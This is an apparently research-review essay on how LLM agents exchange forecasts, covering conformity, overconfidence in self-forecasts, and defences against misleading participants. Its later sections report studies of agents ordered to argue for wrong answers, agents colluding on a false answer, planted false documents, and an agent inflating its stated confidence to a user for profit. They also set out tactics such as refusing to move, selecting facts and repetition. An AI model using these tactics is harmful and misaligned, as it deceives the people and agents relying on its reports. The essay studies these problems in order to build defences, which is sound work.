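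Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested that second step with seven recent models. They built 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate, check or take over. They calculated the best choice at each point. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of scenarios, and the other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

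The weaker performers did respond to evidence. In one pair of cases, the best policy was to keep the basic contract after a partner's success and move to a performance contract after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 moved to the performance contract after the success and to an even more protective one after the failure. They were right to choose more protection after the failure, but they chose too much in both cases. An organiser may do better to keep the records herself and weight the final forecasts by formula.

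She also needs a long record. If the agents' errors are independent, she needs about 180 questions for each agent to separate one that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time by two standard errors. With 20 questions each, the standard error of the difference is 15 percentage points, so a ranking could easily put the agents in the wrong order.

### Do agents follow confidence or accuracy?

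In a forecast exchange, the probability already expresses confidence, so the organiser can't hide confidence without hiding the forecast. The important question is how much weight agents give to a peer's forecast of 95%.

Suppose an agent gives A a 30% chance and then reads a peer's forecast of 95%. If the peer is calibrated, has independent evidence and started from even odds, the agent should multiply its own odds of 3/7 by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and move to 89%. But if peers that say 95% are right only 74% of the time, the agent should multiply by 0.74/0.26 instead and move to just 55%, so taking the stated 95% at face value would make it far too confident.

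Evidence from debates suggests that models respond to stated confidence. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 debated questions about cause and effect, and each was more likely to change its answer when its opponent was more confident. A model that changed its answer often became more confident in its opponent's answer, and one that kept its answer didn't become less confident after criticism. Debate still corrected the first speaker in 577 cases where it was wrong with more than 90% confidence.

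The opponents in *CRAwDAD* chose their own confidence, so the more confident ones may also have been right more often. A model that followed them could have been responding to their accuracy rather than their confidence. To separate the two, researchers would have to keep a peer's answer and reasons fixed and assign its stated confidence at random, for both right and wrong answers. Neither *CRAwDAD* nor the other experiments described here did this.

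Cho and colleagues used a related measure, a peer's perceived confidence, which they defined as the probability an agent had given to the peer's answer beforehand. Agents switched 48% of the time when a peer gave the answer they had ranked second, and 29% when it gave the one they had ranked last. Agents that had been less sure of their own answers also switched more. Seeing their second choice endorsed made agents less accurate overall, most clearly on factual questions. They gave way to answers they already found plausible, and the wrong answers that models tend to share are the plausible ones.

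Stated confidence becomes less useful for judging whether an answer is right as a discussion goes on. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), confidence rose by 5.5 points over discussions that ended on the right answer and by 10.5 points over those that ended on a wrong one. The right answers still finished with somewhat higher confidence, but the wrong ones finished near 90%, so an agent that joined at the end could have learned little from confidence about which answers were right.

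Agents may be most easily swayed by their peers on the questions where an organiser most wants help. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested twelve models on nine tasks and found that each tended to conform most on the tasks that other models found hardest. An ideal reasoner would also rely more on its peers when unsure, but on hard questions the peers are likely to be unsure too, and the confidence they express may not reflect this.

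On balance, the evidence suggests that untrained agents follow their more confident peers, which helps only to the extent that confidence tracks accuracy. The kind of training Zhu and colleagues used may help, but an organiser who can't retrain her agents can use each agent's record on past questions to recalibrate its forecasts, then show its peers the corrected numbers.

### What to show and what to hide

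| Choice | Recommendation | Support |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts | Seal them and keep a copy | Strong |
| Turns | Let all agents revise at the same time | Moderate |
| Running totals | Hide them until the last forecast is in | Moderate |
| Content of messages | Probabilities with reasons, in shuffled order | Moderate |
| Names and credentials | Leave them out, and label each agent's own text correctly | Moderate |
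| Track records | Use long, verified ones, preferably in the final weighting | Weak to moderate |
| Confidence | Show recalibrated probabilities and no separate score | Weak |

Sealing the first forecasts has the strongest argument for it because it takes almost no extra effort and protects against several problems at once. It also preserves the average of the independent forecasts, which the organiser can use if the exchange goes badly. The argument for simultaneous revision is mainly theoretical, since none of these experiments compared it with taking turns while keeping everything else the same.

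Showing agents each other's reasons is the hardest recommendation to make, because reasons persuade agents to switch to worse forecasts as well as better ones. But in InfoDelphi, the exchange improved forecasts only when agents could read each other's reasons. The case for showing reasons is strongest when each agent holds different documents. If all the agents have read the same material, it may be enough to collect their forecasts privately and average them.

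Hiding information also seems more promising than telling agents to resist influence. Du's team found in 2023 that prompts that made agents more stubborn led to better answers, but later results are less encouraging. Cho and colleagues found that prompts meant to control herding had very little effect. Hao and colleagues intervened to make agents switch answers less often, without regard to which answers were right. Harmful and beneficial switches both became rarer, and accuracy didn't detectably improve.

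## When the forecasters are the contestants

Two agents forecasting the result of their own contest have a stake in the answer, unlike the agents in most experiments on forecast exchange and debate. If both expect to win, their forecasts can't converge unless at least one of them gives up that belief.

The closest existing test is *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), in which ten language models debated policy questions in pairs. Each debater argued an assigned side for three rounds and, after every speech, stated its chance of winning as a bet from 0 to 100. Each of the four conditions had 60 debates. In one, the two debaters were different models. In the other three, a model debated a copy of itself and either kept its bets private, was told in its instructions that its chance of winning was exactly 50%, or saw its opponent's bets.

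| Debaters | Average chance, first bet | Average chance, last bet | Gap between the sides, first (points) | Gap, last (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 46 | 67 |
| Copies, private bets | 64.1% | 75.2% | 28 | 50 |
| Copies, informed of 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0 | 14 |
| Copies, public bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 27 | 48 |

The gap is the difference between the two sides' bets, expressed as forecasts of one event. A debater that gives itself a 64.1% chance of winning gives its opponent 35.9%, so two such debaters are 28 points apart on the chance that a given side wins. In all four conditions, the gap grew with every exchange of arguments.

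### Why the bets can't all be reasonable

An organiser can tell that these debaters were overconfident without knowing who won. Exactly one side wins each debate, so the forecasts of calibrated debaters must average 50% across both sides of all the debates. Private evidence can raise one calibrated debater's forecast, but other forecasts must then be lower often enough to keep the average at 50%.

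If both debaters give themselves a 73% chance of winning, their average Brier score is 0.30 whoever wins. If both say 83%, it is 0.36. Lower scores are better, and two debaters who ignored the debate and said 50% would have scored 0.25.

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended above 75%. Calibrated contestants can both be that confident in a single debate, but not often. Suppose that both contestants give themselves at least 75% in a share f of debates, and only one does in a share s. Each debate of the former kind contributes two high forecasts and one win, and each of the latter contributes one high forecast and at most one win. High forecasts therefore come true at a rate of at most

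(f + s) / (2f + s).

For this to reach 75%, s must be at least 2f, and since f + s can't exceed 1, f can't exceed one third. The result for different models is nearly twice that limit. For copies, the shares were 35.0% with private bets and 33.3% with public ones. These are so close to the limit that the averages are better evidence of the copies' overconfidence.

An organiser who has to use such forecasts can average A's estimate of its own chance of winning with 100% minus B's estimate of its own chance, which cancels their shared overconfidence. If both claim 83%, the average is a coherent 50%, but it contains no information about who is stronger.

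### What public bets changed

The condition with public bets most closely resembles a forecast exchange between rivals. Making the bets public had almost no effect. Confidence rose by 10.7 points, against 11.1 when bets were private. The shares of 33.3% and 35.0% correspond to 20 and 21 debates out of 60. The standard error of the difference between those shares is about nine points, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, though it is very unlikely to have missed the agreement that ideal reasoners would reach.

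The agreement theorem implies that ideal reasoners with the same prior would not both have kept expecting to win. The copies probably had similar priors, read the same speeches and saw each other's bets, so their only remaining private evidence was reasoning they had left out of their speeches. An average rise in confidence is a further departure from the ideal, because an ideal reasoner can't expect its own forecast to go up. A speech that improves A's chances must reduce B's by the same amount, so if both sides grow more confident as the speeches accumulate, at least one of them is overrating its own speeches or underrating its opponent's.

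The debaters may not have used each other's numbers. Zhu and colleagues trained their agents to use peers' confidence, and they warn that agents without this training can ignore it even when it is well calibrated. Prasad and Nguyen's models had no such training.

The paper also gives conflicting accounts of what the models in this condition read. The main text describes the condition as lacking the 50% instruction, but the prompt printed in an appendix includes it. The main text seems to be right, because the first bets averaged 63.5%, close to the 64.1% average for copies with private bets and well above the 50.0% average for copies that had read the instruction. If the appendix is right, the result is stranger, because the debaters would have announced bets averaging 63.5% to each other just after reading that the figure was 50%.

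### Other explanations

**The role of advocate.** A debater that states its chances mid-debate may be playing its role rather than giving its actual estimate. Debate prompts often encourage this. The one in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a separate experiment, makes winning the primary objective and forbids debaters to concede. An agent given that prompt might treat a forecast of 40% as a concession. But the copies that had read the 50% instruction were also advocates, and they opened at 50.0%. The role therefore doesn't prevent a modest forecast, though it may be why the forecasts gradually rose afterwards.

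An appendix describes a payoff in which debaters stake tokens on winning, but a stake isn't necessarily a probability. At even money, a debater that estimates its chance of winning at 55% maximises its expected winnings by staking everything. Some high bets may therefore come from debaters that rated themselves only slight favourites. The opening average of 50.0% among informed copies suggests that many models treated the bet as a probability, but a replication should ask for a probability directly and reward it with a proper scoring rule.

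**Uncertainty about the judges** would be a reason to stay near 50%, so it can't justify the high averages. It could explain why two debaters draw opposite conclusions from the same speeches, because each can assume that the judges will value whatever it did well. Prasad and Nguyen's panel of AI judges was hard to predict, and was unanimous in only 38.3% of debates. The side opposing the motion won 71.7% of the debates. A debater that knew this would have adjusted its forecast for its side, but the two sides' forecasts would still have added up to 100%.

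Differences in skill similarly complicate the comparison between models. In the debates reported in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025), OpenAI's o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 80% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 61% of the time. An 80% forecast from o3 against Gemini would be correct, provided Gemini's was 20%. So 50% is the correct average across all debaters, but it isn't a fair benchmark for a single model with weaker or stronger opponents.

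Prasad and Nguyen give examples of debating models that bet strategically, and models also exaggerate in other settings when it benefits them. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), an agent knew its true chance of getting a task right and chose what confidence to report to a user, who then decided whether to delegate the task for a fee. When the best strategy in theory was always to inflate the report, the agent did so about 72% of the time. But bluffing the opponent can't be the main explanation for the high bets in the debates, because bets hidden from the opponent were just as high.

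Models are overconfident even without an opponent. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. The gap was wider on harder questions, because confidence fell more slowly than accuracy. A contest between two copies of a model is about as hard to forecast as a question can be, so this pattern alone is reason to expect a large error. In the *CRAwDAD* debates about cause and effect, neither model's confidence ever fell below 60%. Two agents that rarely state a number under 60% will both claim to be the favourite in any even contest.

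A habit of stating high numbers explains the high first bets better than it explains the rise, because the informed copies started at the right number and then drifted away from it. When a prompt made debaters look for weaknesses in their own case, their confidence rose by about three points, from 67.0% to 70.1%, instead of eleven. Human debaters aren't well calibrated either, and Prasad and Nguyen give a figure of 65% for them.

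### Newer models in other contests

Prasad and Nguyen used models available between February and May 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026, but newer models have forecast in other contests.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, both players forecast the other's next action, announced an intended action, and then chose a real one, which could differ from the announcement. Payne scored the actions on an escalation scale that reaches 1,000 at all-out nuclear war. Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 also underestimated its rivals' aggression by an average of 43 points.

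The worst errors came near a deadline, when a losing rival had little to lose. In one 12-turn game, Claude was far ahead at turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of failing resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini predicted a conventional mobilisation just before GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign. These errors resemble overconfidence, but Payne didn't ask the players for their chances of winning, so we can't tell from the games whether both sides expected to win.

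Some of the most dramatic failures were also partly bad luck. In one game, Gemini predicted a nuclear threat just before GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which a random accident built into the simulation turned into all-out war. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as launching the war, but Gemini's forecast was much closer to GPT-5.2's decision than to the outcome.

The crises also show why a contestant might be right to discount what its rival announces. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low stakes, but once the conflict became nuclear, they usually went further than it had announced. A rival that had checked Claude's record at low stakes would have trusted it too much later. In an exchange of forecasts, a contestant can't easily tell whether a rival's claim of 80% comes from strong preparation, a poor sense of its own chances, or a wish to intimidate. Given that doubt,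 ignoring the claim is defensible, but becoming more confident because of it is not.

Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, tested beliefs about a rival more directly, using a form of chess in which players can secretly transfer the king's role to another piece. Every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was the hidden king. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given a more than 50% chance of being the king, and only one was. The opponent was a simple fixed program, so these errors didn't require clever deception. Pieces left open to capture are less likely to be the hidden king, and a good forecaster would have accounted for that. Flash-Lite was also the worst calibrated of 15 models on a separate benchmark that Joshi cites, and the other models Joshi tested made only 8 to 24 such captures per configuration. This striking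 failure by one small model is therefore a weak basis for predicting how the strongest models would do.

Agents also overrate work they have just finished. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini predicted success on 77% of its tasks and succeeded on 22%. Calibration was generally best when agents reviewed their work by looking for bugs, which is consistent with the effect of the self-criticism prompt in the debates. A general awareness of being overconfident may help less. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that its analytical approach might be making it overconfident, and escalated to a strategic nuclear threat on the same turn.

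The newer evidence makes it plausible that contestants in 2026 would still overrate their chances, but it doesn't show by how much or whether seeing a rival's forecast would now help.

### Stubborn advocates and yielding collaborators

In cooperative debates, by contrast, agents tend to give up their answers too readily. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) argues that sycophancy, or excessive deference between agents, causes debates to end in agreement before any agent has reached the right answer. Together with the contestants that refuse to change their positions, these findings make language models appear both too stubborn and too compliant.

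Kumaran (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found both tendencies in each of Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Choosing an answer made the models more confident in it, and therefore reluctant to change it. They also gave far more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed. These tendencies have opposite effects, so small differences in a task could determine which one prevails.

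Confidence can rise in both settings. In the group discussions studied in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, agents that switched answers became more confident, whether the new answer was right or wrong. Discussion may therefore strengthen an agent's belief in whatever position it holds. A collaborator can switch to its peers' answer and end up confident in it, while an advocate has to keep its position and ends up confident that it will win. This explanation would reconcile the findings, but no experiment has tested it.

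Several features of the tasks differ at once:

| Feature | Contest between advocates | Cooperative debate |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Assigned, with no option to switch | Chosen, and open to revision |
| Question | Will you win? | What is the answer? |
| Other agents' messages | Arguments to rebut | Advice to consider |
| Other agents | One opponent | Often several peers, who may agree with each other |
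| Resolution | A jury's verdict | An answer key |

The studies also use different measures. Conformity studies count changed answers, while Prasad and Nguyen tracked changes in a percentage. A count of changed answers could miss a contestant's drop from 90% to 60% but include a collaborator's move from 51% to 49%.

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma et al., 2025) isolated the effect of competition better than most studies, by giving groups of agents the same tasks with and without a prompt that described the discussion as a zero-sum game in which one agent would win and the losers would be removed from the platform. The four-agent group consisted of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4. Another language model rated the agents' messages for behaviour such as exaggerating their own contributions and attacking their peers.

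On persuasive essays, the average rating for hostile behaviour rose from 0.27 to 1.18 under the competitive prompt, and the score for factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26. On difficult search questions with definite answers, the hostility rating rose only from 0.07 to 0.19, and accuracy fell from 24% to 20%. Comments from a neutral judge after each round reduced hostility in both tasks. They also raised the essays' factual score, but accuracy on the search questions fell to 10%.

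These agents had no assigned side, so a competitive prompt alone can change how they argue. The effect was much weaker on questions with definite answers, which suggests that the lack of a definite answer matters too. But the prompt combined a zero-sum prize with a threat of removal, and Ma and colleagues didn't ask the agents to forecast who would win.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

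An organiser could add forecasts to a design like this one by saving the transcript after each round and asking three forecasters how likely a named side is to win. The forecasters would be the debater itself, a fresh copy told that one side's speeches are its own, and a fresh copy that reads the same transcript as a neutral observer. The organiser would randomise which side the question names, whether the reward depends on winning the debate or only on the accuracy of the forecast, and whether the forecaster sees the opponent's true forecast, an altered one, or none.

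| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A habit of stating high numbers | Forecasts are high for whichever side the question names |
| Favouring text labelled as its own | Fresh copies that think they wrote the speeches are overconfident, and observers aren't |
| Reasoning that never reached the transcript | Only the actual debaters are overconfident |
| Wanting to win | Overconfidence shrinks when only forecast accuracy pays |
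| Ignoring the opponent's forecast | Altering the displayed number changes nothing |

The second explanation has some support. When Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two responses, models shifted towards the one labelled as their own.

To find out why collaborators yield, she would run the same debates with agents that may switch sides, facing either one opponent or three who agree. If the agents yield even to one opponent, the assigned side explains why they were stubborn before. If they yield only to three, the number of peers matters more. Both versions should record probabilities as well as changes of answer, and include a reflection control.

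She would also need more debates than Prasad and Nguyen ran. Each condition needs about 135 debates to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 35% to 20% in the share of debates where both sides put their own chance of winning above 75%. The contests should have outcomes that a program can check, such as games or timed puzzles, so that nobody has to predict a jury's preferences.

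## Guarding against a participant who misleads

A contestant gains if its rival expects to lose, because the rival may then settle, withdraw or prepare less. It can try to persuade the rival by stating a false forecast, giving only the reasons in its own favour, repeating a claim, or refusing to change its number. Honest participants sometimes do the same things, by mistake or because they know something the others don't. Most defences therefore do some harm even when nobody is lying.

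### A rival that never moves

Suppose an honest agent puts A's chance of winning at 40%. Its rival states 90% in every round, and the honest agent moves halfway towards that number each time:

- Round 1: 40 + (90 − 40)/2 = 65%
- Round 2: 65 + (90 − 65)/2 = 77.5%
- Round 3: 77.5 + (90 − 77.5)/2 = 83.75%, or about 83.8%

If an honest agent starts at 40% and each round moves halfway toward a rival that always says 90%, its forecast after n rounds is 90 − 50/2ⁿ percent, which approaches 90%. If both agents had moved halfway, they would have met at 65%, so the rival raised the final forecast by 25 points by not moving. An ideal reasoner would learn from the rival's repeated forecast only if the rival might have given a different one. If the rival would have said 90% whatever it knew, the honest agent has learned nothing and the right forecast is still 40%.

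A rival that gives some ground can still have most of the influence. A formula in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) implies that when two agents keep moving towards each other, each one's influence on the consensus is proportional to the fraction of the gap the other moves per round. Suppose the honest agent starts at 40% and moves half of the way each round, while the rival starts at 90% and moves a tenth of the way. The rival then has five sixths of the influence, and they settle at 5/6 × 90 + 1/6 × 40 = 81.7%.

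Adding honest agents slows the drift toward a misleading agent's forecast but doesn't stop it. Suppose one agent always forecasts 90% and nine honest agents start at 40%. If the honest agents keep adopting the average of all ten forecasts, they reach 45% after one round and 73% after ten, and eventually converge to 90%. *Using Gaussian Mixtures to Model Evolving Multi-Modal Beliefs Across Social Media* (2025) gives a general condition under which agents converge when they average their beliefs with one agent whose belief is fixed.

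An organiser can limit the damage by allowing only one or two revisions. The honest agent can also keep giving weight to its own first forecast, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model of opinion change, which *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) uses as a baseline. If the agent always averages its original 40% with the forecast it would otherwise have moved to, it stops at 56.7%. But if the rival's 90% was right, the agent ends 33 points too low.

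Language-model agents follow these averaging rules only loosely. Under the rules, no forecast can leave the range of the first forecasts, but *Hidden Anchors* reports that agents' forecasts can. InfoDelphi's three agents, for example, all began at 98% and then rose above 99%. Stubborn agents may also have less influence than the rules imply. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), stubborn agents made up as much as 10% of a population but shifted its average opinion by at most 0.15 on the study's scale. Their main effect was to prevent agreement, and among Llama agents the consensus rate fell from 100% to 0%.

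Easily persuaded agents can go wrong even when no stubborn agent is pushing them. The groups in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) began with an average opinion of 0.50, and their agents largely believed whatever they heard. GPT-5.4 groups settled at 0.50, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 groups settled at 0.15 and Llama 4 Scout groups at 0.01 because their agents kept misreading one another's messages in the same direction.

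### What one false number does to the pooled forecast

Suppose two honest agents forecast 40% and 45%, and a third falsely states 99%. The organiser can pool the three numbers in several ways:

- **Median:** the middle forecast is 45%.
- **Mean:** (40 + 45 + 99)/3 = 61%.
- **Average of log-odds:** the log-odds are ln(40/60) = −0.41, ln(45/55) = −0.20 and ln(99/1) = 4.60. Their average is 1.33, which converts back to 79%.
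- **Log-odds weighted by extremity**, as in InfoDelphi: (4.60² − 0.41² − 0.20²)/(4.60 + 0.41 + 0.20) = 4.02, or 98%.

The median looks like the obvious choice until one asks what happens if the 99% is honest. Suppose all honest forecasts come from calibrated agents that started from even odds and hold independent evidence. Without the third agent, the pooled odds are 2/3 × 9/11 = 6/11, a probability of 35%. With an honest 99%, they are 6/11 × 99 = 54, or 98%. The table shows how much each rule worsens the expected Brier score compared with the right forecast:

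| Rule | Pooled forecast | Loss if the 99% is false | Loss if the 99% is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 45% | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Mean | 61% | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Average of log-odds | 79% | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Extremity-weighted | 98% | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The ranking reverses completely. In this example the median beats the mean only if the probability that the 99% forecast is a lie exceeds about 72%. This comparison favors extreme forecasts because it assumes that an honest 99% is calibrated, and language models' extreme forecasts often aren't. The probability of a lie also depends on the rule, since participants have a reason to exaggerate when the rule rewards it.

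The mean at least limits how far one participant can move it. Even a false forecast of 100% would raise it only to 62%. The average of log-odds has no such limit, and a false forecast of 99.9% would raise it to 89%. An organiser who prefers log-odds can cap forecasts before pooling them. With a cap at 95%, the result in this example is 69%.

*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) finds that, under absolute error, the best rule against the worst possible lies is a truncated mean, which drops the most extreme reports at both ends and averages the rest. With three forecasts and one dropped from each end, this is the median. The result holds only while the share of liars stays below a bound that depends on the experts' evidence. The worst-case loss depends on that share, not on the number of liars, so ten liars among thirty experts are as bad as one among three.

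Taking the median doesn't protect a group of two from a false forecast, because the median of two numbers is their mean. An honest 40% and a false 99% give 69.5%. Other formulas don't help if they use only the two numbers and treat both agents alike, because they give the same answer whichever forecast is false. Two rival agents therefore need more than their two forecasts, such as a past record, evidence they can check, or a third forecaster with no stake in the contest.

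Taking the median protects larger groups from a misleading agent, but it also means ignoring a lone agent that knows better. In InfoDelphi's Monad question, the median of the first forecasts was 93%, although the agent with the sale page had said 1%.

### Selected facts, stated certainty and repetition

A participant can mislead without saying anything false. Suppose ten independent facts bear on a contest, each making one outcome twice as likely as the other, and five favour each side. Together they leave even odds. A rationale that lists only the five facts on one side supports odds of 2⁵ = 32 to 1, or 97%. Checking those facts won't reveal the omission, because they are all true. An agent that holds the other five can restore the balance, and an agent that knows another participant is choosing what to mention should ask why it has heard nothing against that participant's case.

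Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured how the form of a false claim affects its influence. They had 23 open models answer questions alone and then again after reading scripted answers from peers. The questions came from MMLU, from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and from SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts without offering options. The table shows how many of the models' right answers changed to the peers' wrong one:

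| Peers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong majority, one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| All wrong, plain statement | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| All wrong, stated with certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| All wrong, with a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Claiming certainty made the wrong peers less persuasive on all three tests. This is useful evidence because, unlike in *CRAwDAD*, the peers' stated confidence changed while their answer stayed the same. But these peers expressed certainty in words and were always wrong, so the result doesn't show how a model would treat a false forecast of 99%.

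The reasons added little, perhaps because they were only one line long. Full reasoning had more influence than bare answers in the tests by Batra and colleagues.

Repeating a claim may sway a model even when the claim has no identifiable source. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) inserted six lines asserting an answer between two readings of a question, and varied only who, if anyone, appeared to be speaking. Most of the effect didn't depend on a speaker. An organiser can reduce the effect of repetition by showing each participant's latest message once and removing copies quoted elsewhere, and an honest participant would lose only some emphasis.

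### Debaters with orders to argue for a wrong answer

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with a deliberately misleading debater. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds and then voted. One copy was told to defend a given wrong answer and was reminded to do so in each round. The group's accuracy was 10 to almost 40 percentage points lower than in an honest debate, across four sets of questions.

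Much of that loss could have occurred without any persuasion, because the misleading agent also had a vote. In the earlier example, three independent agents are each right 70% of the time, and their majority is right 78.4% of the time. If one of them always votes for the wrong answer, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which happens 49% of the time. The group's accuracy falls by about 29 percentage points even though no agent has changed its answer after hearing from the others.

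The change in accuracy between the first and last rounds is a better measure of persuasion. GPT-3.5 groups lost 20 to 30 points, while results for GPT-4o groups ranged from a loss of 6 to a gain of 9. Agreement with the misleading agent fell among GPT-4o agents and rose among all the others. When the misleading agent drafted several arguments and sent the one rated most convincing, accuracy fell by a further 7 to 8 points for both GPT models on one test.

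Amayuelas and colleagues found that extending the debate to as many as nine rounds didn't bring agents that had adopted the wrong answer back to the right one. Groups of up to six agents were more accurate overall but still got worse from round to round. With only two agents, accuracy was close to zero, partly because a one-to-one tie leaves no majority for the right answer. Warning the honest agents that another agent might be misleading them helped most models, but not all.

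Newer work also finds that groups can go wrong with little persuasion. In *MADBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three of five agents, mostly running on GPT-4o, collude on a wrong answer. A coordinating model then read the responses and chose the final answer. The final answer became wrong on 28.3% of the tasks that the group had solved without the attack, but only 3.3% of the honest agents that started with the right answer gave it up. The coordinating model usually rejected the colluders' answer, which a plain majority vote would have chosen every time.

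An honest agent can also bring false evidence into a debate. When Liu and colleagues planted a false document in the material that agents could search, the attack's success rate against a debate was 74% of its rate against a single agent.

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, studied one agent that reads five peers' answers and then decides alone. They instructed up to five of the peers to argue for the same wrong option. Most models withstood one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy collapsed at three. With five, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. Accuracy also collapsed at three when the deciding agent was o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering.

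Ko and colleagues found that a single misleading peer did more damage when they lengthened its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs. The honest peers in their published example kept to one sentence. On questions about social stereotypes, Qwen2.5 7B lost 3 to 4 points. The larger 14B model lost about 10 points when the text settled the answer, and almost none when the correct response was that the answer couldn't be known. A longer argument also makes more claims, so the experiment can't show that length alone was persuasive. An equal word limit for all participants would reduce the effect, but it would also limit an honest agent that has complicated evidence to explain.

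More capable models were more persuasive, and models also seemed more persuasive to readers from their own model family. On several tasks, Qwen2.5 14B misled Qwen readers more than GPT-4o did.

The set-up probably made the deciding agent easier to mislead. It was told to base its answer on the peers' responses, and it gave no answer of its own beforehand. In the main experiments it was also told not to explain its reasons. The collapse at three is therefore more relevant to agents that summarise others' opinions than to contestants who begin with forecasts of their own.

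Across these studies, knowledge seems to protect models better than size. When all the peers were wrong, the models Hussain and Nielbo tested abandoned between 1.8% and 83.7% of their correct MMLU answers. More accurate models abandoned fewer, with a correlation of −0.64, while the number of parameters a model used had almost no relation to how often it abandoned a correct answer.

### Whether one correct dissenter can rescue the group

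Hussain and Nielbo's models gave up fewer of their right answers when an otherwise wrong group included a correct dissenter than when the group was unanimously wrong. The share they gave up fell by 7.5 percentage points on MMLU and by 16 on SimpleQA. A dissenter that gave a different wrong answer brought no clear benefit, so breaking the unanimity wasn't enough. The correct dissenter repeated the answer the model had already given alone, so it supported a right answer rather than correcting a wrong one.

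Correcting a wrong majority is much harder. The deciding agents in the experiments by Ko and colleagues collapsed although two of their five peers were still answering honestly. Hao's GPT-4o agents were right only 14% of the time when one of four peers was correct. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, a correct agent that faced disagreement gave in to wrong reasoning in 35–40% of cases. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) even reports a case in which a single dissenter made a model conform more.

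*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that groups rarely reversed a wrong consensus, but these reversals were the changes most strongly associated with final accuracy. *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026) tried to produce more of them with a small classifier outside the debate, trained on debate records to decide when to overturn the majority. In split debates among three different models, the minority was right about a quarter of the time, and 81.2% of the classifier's reversals were correct. A language model given the same job made the group less accurate.

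None of He's debates is described as including a deliberate liar. This matters because a lone liar is in the minority, so a system that sometimes sides with the minority could let the liar win when a plain vote would not.

### Defences, and what they cost when the rival is honest

Hussain and Nielbo tested several prompts that tell a model to stand firm. They measured resistance, which is how often a model keeps a right answer when its peers are wrong, and receptivity, which is how often it gives up a wrong answer when its peers are right. The strongest prompt from earlier work raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity by 15.3 points, so it helps overall only if right agents meet wrong peers about twice as often as wrong agents meet right ones. Every prompt that clearly raised resistance also lowered receptivity, including one that the researchers wrote to avoid that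 loss.

**Evidence that others can check.** Asking models to work through the question before answering was the only intervention that improved both resistance and receptivity. On MMLU subjects where a model can derive the answer, such as mathematics, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. It had no clear effect on subjects that depend on recall, and on GPQA it raised resistance but lowered receptivity. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects this way after seeing the overall pattern, though an independent rater reproduced the division almost exactly.

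Nobody can derive the winner of a contest from first principles, so contestants would need other checks, such as a test result or a document that a neutral party can inspect. An honest contestant may have to reveal its preparation to provide such evidence. If that would help its opponent, its silence is not a sign of dishonesty. An organiser can keep these details from the opponent by inspecting the evidence privately and reporting only how strongly it favours each side.

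**Sealed first forecasts** stop an honest participant from simply copying a rival and place almost no burden on it. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, found that a model shown another's answer first generally adopted it, even when it would have answered differently alone. Sealing also lets the organiser see how far each participant later moved. It does not correct a first forecast that is already false.

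Weighting forecasts by past accuracy can reduce a misleading agent's influence. If a poor record cuts the third agent's weight to 10% and the honest agents share the rest equally, the mean in the earlier example is 48% instead of 61%. But this method also discounts an honest agent with a poor record or none. If such an agent forecasts 99% and is right, the pooled forecast is about 50 points too low. Past accuracy also offers little protection against a participant that is honest only until the stakes are high. Claude's announcements in Payne's crises followed a similar pattern and were reliable only at low stakes.

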